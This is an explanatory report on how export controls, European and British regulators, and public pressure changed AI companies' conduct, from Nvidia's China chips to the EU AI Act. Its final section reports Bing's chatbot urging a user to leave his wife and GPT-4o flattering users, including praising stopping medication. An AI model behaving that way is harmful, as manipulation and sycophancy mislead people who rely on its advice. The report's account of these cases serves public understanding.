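In October 2022, the United States issued a rule that barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. This left Nvidia with less freedom than IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, which could largely decide for themselves how to answer critics of facial recognition. By the end of the year, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a modified chip it had designed to stay within the limits.

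Export limits had shaped American encryption products in the 1990s in much the same way, but chips are much harder to copy than software.

### Thresholds and the chips designed around them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October. BIS (2022) justified the rule by warning that advanced chips could aid weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. Exporters needed a licence to send a covered chip to China, and officials would normally refuse one.

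The rule covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a computing performance score of 4,800, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The second threshold was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes per second. This speed matters because developers split the training of a large model across many chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave chips idle.

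Nvidia kept its chips' computing performance but slowed the links between them. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* points out that the 2022 rule did not limit a processor's performance if its links were slow enough.

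BIS concluded that these chips were almost as good for training AI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2023 BIS stopped counting link speed and barred any chip that scored 4,800 or more. To stop companies from joining many smaller chips together, it added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It barred chips that scored at least 1,600 if their density was 5.92 or more. Exporters also had to notify the government about chips in a lower band, which began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2, according to Export Compliance Daily. DIGITIMES (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the affected products, along with the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold to gamers.

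Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370 and had a density of about 2.9, both just below the lower band. Because BIS no longer counted link speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the same link speed as the H100.

| Chip | Computing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Status for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Barred in 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Built for the 2022 limits, barred in 2023 |
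| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Barred in 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Built for the 2022 limits, barred in 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | Built for the 2023 limits, licence required from April 2025 |

Regulation almost certainly caused these designs. No customer wants slower links, and when BIS changed what it measured, Nvidia restored the links and cut computing performance instead. Without the rules, Nvidia would have sold China the same A100s and H100s it sold elsewhere. But Nvidia chose to make special chips rather than give up the market, which partly defeated the 2022 rule and led BIS to write a stricter one.

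### Permission from Washington, refusal from Beijing

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for inventory and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed itself in July after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied against the restriction. In August Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold few of them.

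Trump went further in December 2025 and said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the computing performance of an H100 and more memory. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff.

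Few chips arrived at first, and testimony in July 2026 described H200 exports as "minimal". Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips.

The Chinese government had become the main obstacle by then. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. The number comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same assumed price, the stockpile would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, so most of it cannot have been part of that quarter's sales.

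On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not say why or for how long, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned the week before, members of Congress from both parties were pressing Nvidia over its Chinese sales, and the government had just issued a new rule. Any of these might have prompted the decision. The halt probably had little effect, since China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

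The new rule dealt with chips outside China. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in about 20 other countries, access to more than 12 million units of computing performance (about 750 H100s). *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such companies. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule had already prohibited such rentals, a position that surprised many of the companies involved.

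The policy may change again. Trump had never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but after meeting Xi Jinping later that week he suggested that such sales might begin in two or three years, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported.

### How much computing power Chinese developers lost

Prices suggest a severe shortage of AI chips in mainland China. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) there, roughly three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that the rules still allowed. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders. The American controls explain only part of the shortage, because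 demand for AI computing was growing quickly everywhere and Beijing's import limits also raised prices.

Estimates of China's computing power and supply of AI chips are rough. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers and China had about 15 per cent. The database covered only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose restricted chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei has since gained market share, but separate American limits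 on chipmaking equipment restrict its production.

The best technical evidence of leakage comes from the weights of Chinese models. Before training a model, a developer sets its weights to random numbers. The chip's cores generate these numbers in parallel, so their pattern depends on the number of cores, which is 132 for Hopper chips and 148 or 152 for Blackwell chips. Traces of the numbers survive training. In November 2026 Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* compared the published weights of Chinese models with the patterns that each type of chip produces. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper.

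The matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. Across about 6 trillion combinations, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary variation, and the weakest reported test was at 20. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

However, a developer could create the starting numbers on one chip and train on others. The method also cannot locate the chips, so it does not distinguish smuggling from renting, which Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* treated as legal at the time. Among the models the researchers could analyze, the newest from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese developers still matched Hopper, so Blackwell use was far from universal.

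Unemployment Labs estimates that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. A Blackwell chip has more than twice the computing performance of an H100, so the November rule's limit is equal to about 330 Blackwells. If Chinese developers rented the chips abroad, the rule would have applied to all of these runs at the central estimates. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

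The controls have therefore very probably reduced Chinese developers' computing power, but by less than one would expect from a list of barred chips. Nobody has a reliable figure for the reduction.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. People also use the lag of open-weight models as a stand-in for this gap, because many leading Chinese models are open. Epoch put that lag at about three months in October 2025, though its figure includes American open models such as Meta's. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

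All of these figures could understate the real gap. A developer can tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks, or train it on the answers of a stronger American model, which takes much less computing power than developing the same ability from scratch. Cyber tasks also test only one kind of skill. Release dates can distort the gap in either direction, because a company may finish a model months before releasing it.

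Even an exact figure for the lag would not show how much of it the controls caused. Chinese developers might have trailed anyway, because American companies started earlier and had more money. European developers, who could buy any Nvidia chip they could afford, have not matched the best American models either.

The most direct evidence that the shortage mattered comes from DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. Admitting a specific weakness in a new product does not help to sell it, which makes the explanation more credible, although a company might blame an embargo for its own failings.

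DeepSeek's successes are weaker evidence against the controls than many people thought in January 2025, when its R1 model alarmed American investors. R1 was built on V3, which DeepSeek had trained on H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until a new rule barred them in late 2023. V3 therefore shows what a good team could do under the 2022 rule. Similarly, if some Chinese developers were using Blackwell chips in 2026, the models of that year don't show what Chinese developers can do without those chips.

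### What DeepSeek's engineers did about the limits

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours. It estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours on H100s to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released five months before V3.

DeepSeek clearly chose some of its methods to suit the H800. In a 2025 paper about V3's hardware, its engineers explained that they had avoided tensor parallelism during training because the links between H800s were slow. Tensor parallelism is a common technique that divides the calculations within each layer of a model among several chips, which then have to exchange data at every layer. The engineers also assigned 20 of each chip's 132 cores to moving data instead of calculating, and arranged the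 work so that the chips could calculate while data was in transit.

The largest savings came from methods that would have helped on any chip. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) but uses only 37 billion of them to process each word or part of a word. This design is called a mixture of experts. Google researchers had published models of this kind years earlier, and the French company Mistral released one in 2023. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory and computation, and Nvidia had designed the H100 to handle such numbers. A third method compresses what the model stores about the text it has already read, which lowers the cost of running the model for every user.

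It is harder to tell whether other choices were responses to the export controls. DeepSeek sent each piece of text to experts on at most four machines, to reduce traffic between them. In any large cluster, links between machines are slower than links inside a machine, so this limit would also have helped a company with H100s.

Export controls only partly explain DeepSeek's efficiency. They forced its engineers to work around slow links between chips. A shortage of chips also makes every efficient method more valuable, so the controls probably added some urgency to the engineers' work and may have led DeepSeek to adopt some methods sooner. But DeepSeek had good reason to pursue efficiency anyway. American developers want it too, since they can use the computing power they save on a larger model.

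### Arguments over the controls

Supporters argue that computing power is the one ingredient of AI that a government can still withhold, since research papers and engineers cross borders easily. They also think that even a lead of a few months matters if AI is improving quickly and has military uses. They see the smuggling and renting as reasons to enforce the rules better, and Chinese companies' willingness to pay triple for a server as evidence of how much those companies need the chips.

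Huang's main argument against the controls was that Chinese developers who couldn't buy from Nvidia would buy from Huawei, which could use the revenue to improve its chips and eventually compete with Nvidia elsewhere. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. Kessler defended the January 2026 rule in similar terms. Nvidia had a great deal to gain from this argument, since Huang said the restrictions had cut its share of the Chinese market for AI data centre chips from nearly all to nothing.

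Beijing's behaviour complicates the arguments for and against the controls. If Chinese officials keep out chips that Washington has cleared for sale, allowing more sales will not keep China dependent on Nvidia. But officials may be so wary of American chips partly because the United States cut off the supply in 2022. Although China had already made building its own chip industry a goal of its 2015 industrial plan, without the controls its companies would have had less reason to use worse domestic chips while that industry developed.

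By late 2026, Chinese and American restrictions were probably each enough to cause the H200 shortage in China. Beijing was blocking most of the chips, and American licences limited the supply. The separate effect of the American rules was clearer in 2023 and 2024, when Chinese companies had the money to buy H100s and their own government was not stopping them.

Nobody can observe a China that never faced the controls, and no other country is similar enough to stand in for it. The November rule may provide a somewhat better test than the earlier ones, because it closes a major route to Blackwell chips on a known date. If BIS enforces it and Chinese models then fall further behind, the shortage of computing power will be a more likely explanation. But Chinese chips will also have improved by then, and American developers may have more computing power than before. The investment bank Jefferies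 forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue in the following year. Kress expected no loss, because other customers were already waiting for the chips.

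## European and British regulators and the AI companies

American export controls restrict the chips a developer needs to train a model. European regulators mostly act later, when a company wants to use Europeans' data or offer them a product. They can set conditions on access to about 450 million people in the European Union (EU) and nearly 70 million in the United Kingdom.

### Italy and ChatGPT

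On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Ten days earlier, a software bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details.

Besides the bug, the Garante complained that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no clear legal ground for using it to train models, and did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13. The fine could have reached 4 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover. OpenAI blocked Italian users almost at once.

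In April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

| Demand | OpenAI's response by 28 April |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it uses personal data in training | Published a notice and linked its privacy policy from the sign-up page |
| Stop relying on its contract with users to justify training | Relied on "legitimate interests" instead |
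| Let users and non-users object to training on their data | Created an online form for people across Europe |
| Correct false statements about people, or erase them if it could not | Offered erasure and said it could not yet make corrections |
| Ask users' ages at once and plan proper age verification | Asked new users for a birth date and existing Italian users to confirm their age |
| Tell Italians through the media about their rights | Not yet due |

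(Legitimate interests are a ground on which a company may use personal data without consent, if the use is necessary for a lawful aim and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim.)

The order very probably caused most of these changes. They closely matched the Garante's list, OpenAI made them within weeks, and it had little commercial reason to offer an objection form to people who had never used ChatGPT. The Italian order also led OpenAI to offer the form in the rest of Europe.

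The cause of another change is less clear. On 25 April OpenAI let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which also kept their new conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Reuters that the feature came from months of work and not from the Italian ban. She may well have been right, since the four weeks after the ban were a short time to build and launch such a feature worldwide. But OpenAI had an interest in presenting the change as voluntary.

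The ban itself had a weaker effect on access. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to get around internet blocks rose.

Age verification, probably the most expensive demand, went less well. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for lacking an adequate system for checking ages. OpenAI said it would appeal.

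The Garante's influence also depended on how much a company wanted to do business in Europe. In January 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the Chinese company told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The Garante had to apply a general privacy law to a new kind of product, whereas the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains rules written for AI. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Legislators added them later and made them stricter after ChatGPT appeared. In late 2023, after lobbying by the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace most of these duties with self-regulation, but they only partly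 succeeded.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide new general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Open models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

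The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) times the number of tokens in the training data. By this estimate, the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, which is over the threshold, and DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of it. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

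The Act states these duties in general terms, so independent experts drafted a more detailed Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Companies took part in the drafting, and *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that the AI industry received preferential treatment in the process.

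CookieLawInfo's *Privacy Roundup August 2025* (2025) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Mistral also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Act still binds both companies, so they have to show in other ways that they meet the duties covered by the parts of the Code they did not sign.

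Much of the safety chapter describes what leading developers were already doing. Anthropic published a policy for testing and containing dangerous models in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed by May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish such policies. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the third draft of the Code with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety measures, they found at least five companies that described something similar. Those practices cannot count as effects of the Code, although the prospect of regulation may have encouraged some of them.

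The Code probably had more effect on companies that were behind. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety policy and said a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline and published the revised version on 20 August, less than three weeks after the legal duties began. The timing suggests that the Act or the Code pushed xAI to finish, though the company had also faced public criticism for being late.

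The clearest new practice for the leading developers is reporting to a regulator. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each new model with systemic risk, normally before releasing it. Developers had long published accounts of their safety tests, but they decided what to include and could stop at any time. Outsiders cannot easily judge what effect the reports have had, because companies may submit them confidentially. The training data summary and the copyright policy also went beyond what most developers had published, but even an accurate summary can lack the detail a writer or artist needs to tell whether a company used their work.

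The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

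As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used these powers to fine a developer or order a model off the market. Four months is too short to conclude that it won't. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, it opened a case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. The Commission may also have asked companies for information without announcing it, and a company that expects a request may change its conduct before receiving one.

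### How companies and governments changed the AI Act

AI companies also influenced regulation. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
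|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus did not postpone the main duties for general-purpose models. It added a ban on AI-made intimate images of people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026.

Companies and governments had campaigned for a delay for over a year. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the Commission that regulation was holding back European technology companies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules, and soon afterwards the Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including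 Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause that month, but in November the Commission proposed pausing the rules for high-risk systems. The British law firm TLT (2026) reported in a June briefing that the EU had provisionally agreed on the new dates.

Helberger and colleagues attribute the Commission's change of direction partly to pressure from the Trump administration and a handful of large technology companies. They also point out that Europe had long had a strong industry lobby, and that France and Germany wanted more business-friendly rules. Their 2025 survey in six countries, however, found that citizens did not favour deregulation or unchecked AI innovation.

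The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay. Companies were supposed to prove compliance by following technical standards, and the European standards bodies had fallen far behind schedule. Some delay was likely even without the lobbying, because companies would otherwise have had to comply with the law before the standards were ready. The lobbying probably had more effect on the length of the delay and on the Commission's willingness to reopen a law it had celebrated as a flagship a year earlier.

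Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money to meet a deadline that their slower rivals no longer faced. The D.C. Circuit had worried that Ford would end up in this position when it seemed to be ahead of General Motors in controlling exhaust emissions.

### Meta's training data and the British regulator

The UK left the EU but kept almost the same privacy law, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces. The ICO's dealings with Meta offer unusually good evidence of what a company would have done if left alone, because Meta had already announced its plan. It planned to train AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe from 26 June 2024.

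In June 2024 the ICO (2024) said that Meta had agreed, at its request, to pause its plan to train AI on British users' data. Meta went ahead in September, and the ICO (2024) reported that the company had by then made it simpler for people to object and given them longer to do so. The regulator stressed that it had not approved the training. ITPro's *Meta will go ahead with plans to use UK data* notes that Meta was already using data from other places, including the United States.

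In the EU, Meta paused at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises it there because its European headquarters are in Dublin. The campaign group noyb also filed complaints in several countries. Meta waited until May 2025, when the Irish regulator accepted its revised plans, as LexisNexis' *Information law weekly* (2025) reported. The regulators delayed Meta's use of this data by about three months in Britain and eleven in the EU, and made it easier for people to refuse, but did not stop it.

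### Ten developers and a two-year review

In 2025 the ICO began a broader programme. It chose 11 developers based on how likely they were to break the law, their share of the British market and their use of riskier training data. It later opened a formal investigation of xAI over its Grok chatbot and paused its talks with the company, which left ten developers.

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that all ten companies had "made, or committed to make" changes. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The announcement describes the changes only as clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. TLT and two legal publications give more detail in their accounts of the full findings.

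| Developer | Change | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Explained to people who don't use its products why it processes their data at each stage of building a model | Made |
| Several, not named | Published separate privacy notices about training, or updated existing ones | Made |
| Apple | Add the purposes of its training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters to its privacy documents and legal assessment | Promised |
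| Several, not named | Update legal assessments and privacy policies, and provide evidence of how well their training approaches work | Promised |
| Several, not named | Improve how they handle people's requests about their data | Made by some, promised by others |

The examples from Anthropic and Apple come from Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) describes the new notices and the promised assessments, and National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* also covers the handling of requests.

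The faults behind these changes were fairly basic. Some developers justified using personal data by citing broad aims, such as improving their products, and had little evidence that they needed the data. TLT cites notices that said only that training data "may incidentally include personal data". Some developers refused all requests of a certain kind without looking at them individually. According to National Law Review, many did not properly understand whether their training data contained personal information.

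Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* objects that existing law already covered everything the regulator asked for. This is a fair criticism of the companies, and of the regulator for its patience with them. It also suggests that a law may have little effect until somebody checks compliance. Well before the programme began, Almond (2024) wrote for the ICO in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their information* that the industry had a "serious lack of transparency", especially about training data. Two years later, several of the largest developers had new notices.

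Other pressures could have produced the same notices. In December 2024, the EU's privacy regulators jointly published their view of how the GDPR applies to AI models, and from August 2025 the AI Act required a public summary of training data. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes five years of supervision in Ireland on many of the same issues, including transparency, legal grounds and the right to object. No similar group of developers was free of all these demands, so it is uncertain how much the ICO contributed. Its influence is probably greatest on documents that deal specifically with British law.

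Most of the listed changes are to documents and procedures. They help people find out what a company does with their data and object to it, but leave the models largely unchanged. The ICO also took positions that could eventually affect model design. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* explains that a trained model may itself fall under privacy law if someone can extract personal data from it or use it to single out an individual. TLT adds that developers probably process sensitive data, such as health or religion data, unless they can show otherwise, and should filter it out when no legal exception applies.

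Strict enforcement of those positions would be very disruptive, because nobody has a reliable way to remove one person's data from a finished model. The ICO acknowledged that current training methods make it technically hard to comply with the law, and said it was raising the problem with the government. Ministers could respond by changing the law to fit the models. The ICO is monitoring the companies' promises, and has warned that it will intervene against companies that expose people to avoidable harm (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

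### Products that reached Europe late

Developers can also respond to European rules by keeping a product out of Europe for a while.

| Product | Release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Company's or regulator's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | The Irish regulator had not received enough information about privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Meta blamed the dispute over training data |
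| Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU users | Meta called European regulation unpredictable |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple cited the EU's competition rules |

Critics of European regulation blame the law for such delays. Others suspect that companies withhold products to turn customers against the rules. When Apple announced its delay in June 2024, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the company was in effect admitting that its AI features would harm competition.

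Privacy law almost certainly delayed Bard's launch in the EU. The Irish regulator said in June 2023 that Google had told it about the planned launch only recently and had not supplied a privacy assessment. Google launched Bard there a month later, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

Apple's delay in bringing AI features to iPhones in the EU also seems to have been a response to the law, though it may have been partly tactical. The Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to open some of their products to rivals, covered the operating systems of iPhones and iPads but not of Macs. In October 2024, Apple released its AI features in the United States and on Macs in the EU, but not on iPhones there. The technology and the customers were much the same, so the difference probably came from the law, or at least from Apple's reading of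 it. Apple released the features on European iPhones at the end of March 2025, in an update that also added French, German and several other languages. The law had not changed. Apple may have needed the five months to work out how to comply, or it may have overstated the difficulty.

Meta's explanation for withholding its assistant was weaker. In June 2024 it said it could not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being because, without training on Europeans' posts, it could offer them only a second-rate product. In March 2025 it launched a limited version in the EU anyway, which it said had not been trained on EU users' data. No regulator had forbidden the assistant itself. The pause on training may have made the product less attractive to Meta, but the nine-month delay was largely the company's own choice.

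Britain is a useful comparison because the EU's AI Act and Digital Markets Act do not apply there. Meta AI reached Britain in October 2024, five months before the EU, under almost the same privacy law. The gap therefore had more to do with how regulators applied the law, and how Meta expected them to apply it, than with its wording. OpenAI, by contrast, left Britain and Switzerland as well as the EU out of the December 2024 launch of its video generator Sora, which reached all three at the end of February 2025. Rules that exist only in the EU therefore cannot fully explain that delay.

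## Chatbots after press exposure, lawsuits and new state laws

Since 2023, companies have repeatedly changed how their chatbots talk, often within days of an embarrassing news report or a lawsuit. Most of these changes came before any law specifically required them, and European privacy regulators had little effect on them.

### Bing's five-question limit

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on a model from OpenAI. A week later Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent two hours chatting with it. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), published on 16 February, described how the chatbot, under the name Sydney, produced messages declaring love for him and urging him to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day.

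Microsoft had received warnings long before the column appeared, although the order of events suggests that the column caused the limit. In November 2022 a tester in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that an earlier version had produced the words "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, Matsakis (2023) found another user there who wanted the company to remove the bot or fix it completely. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, first said that testing had brought no complaints of this kind, then conceded that his team had missed some. His account is hard to reconcile with *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (The Star, 2023), which reports that Microsoft had spent months trying to fix such responses.

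OpenAI had also advised Microsoft to train the model further before adding it to Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

Other users were publishing strange conversations before Roose did. Pringle (2023) covered them in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*, two days before Roose's column. On 15 February Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and suggested adding a tool to start afresh. The same day its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the company might try limiting conversation length.

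Microsoft therefore seems to have been considering a limit before the column came out. But Scott was answering Roose's questions for the column, so the company knew it was coming. The blog post mentions "a few 2 hour chat sessions", one of which may have been Roose's.

The size of the limit is more informative, because Microsoft set it at five questions after noticing trouble at 15. The stricter limit did Microsoft little harm, since it reported that most people found their answer within five questions. Some users still objected, and the company began loosening the limit four days after setting it.

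| Date in 2023 | Questions per conversation | Questions per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |

(The later figures come from Digital Trends (2023), Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023) and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).)

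Microsoft would probably still have added a limit or a reset button within weeks without Roose's column, because the other reports described the same fault. The column probably made the limit come sooner and start lower. Publicity as a whole mattered more than any one article. Three months of forum complaints had not led to a limit, although far fewer people were using the chatbot then.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

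OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 with even less outside pressure. It finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on 27 April that it flattered people too much. The company began restoring the previous version the next day and finished within about 24 hours.

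No court or regulator could have acted that quickly, and early news reports mostly repeated what users had posted. OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen, since a chatbot that praises everything is not much use for advice. OpenAI also still had a copy of the old version, so restoring it was easy.

In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI traced part of the problem to feedback from users. During training, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and the new score weakened the effect of other scores that had limited flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its standard tests and a trial with users had gone well. It had no specific test for flattery. Afterwards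 it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

Users' complaints very probably caused the withdrawal of that version that week. But customers don't always push for safer behaviour, and someone who has become attached to a chatbot is unlikely to complain that it is too affectionate. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many people missed GPT-4o's warmth that the company restored the model for paying subscribers within days.

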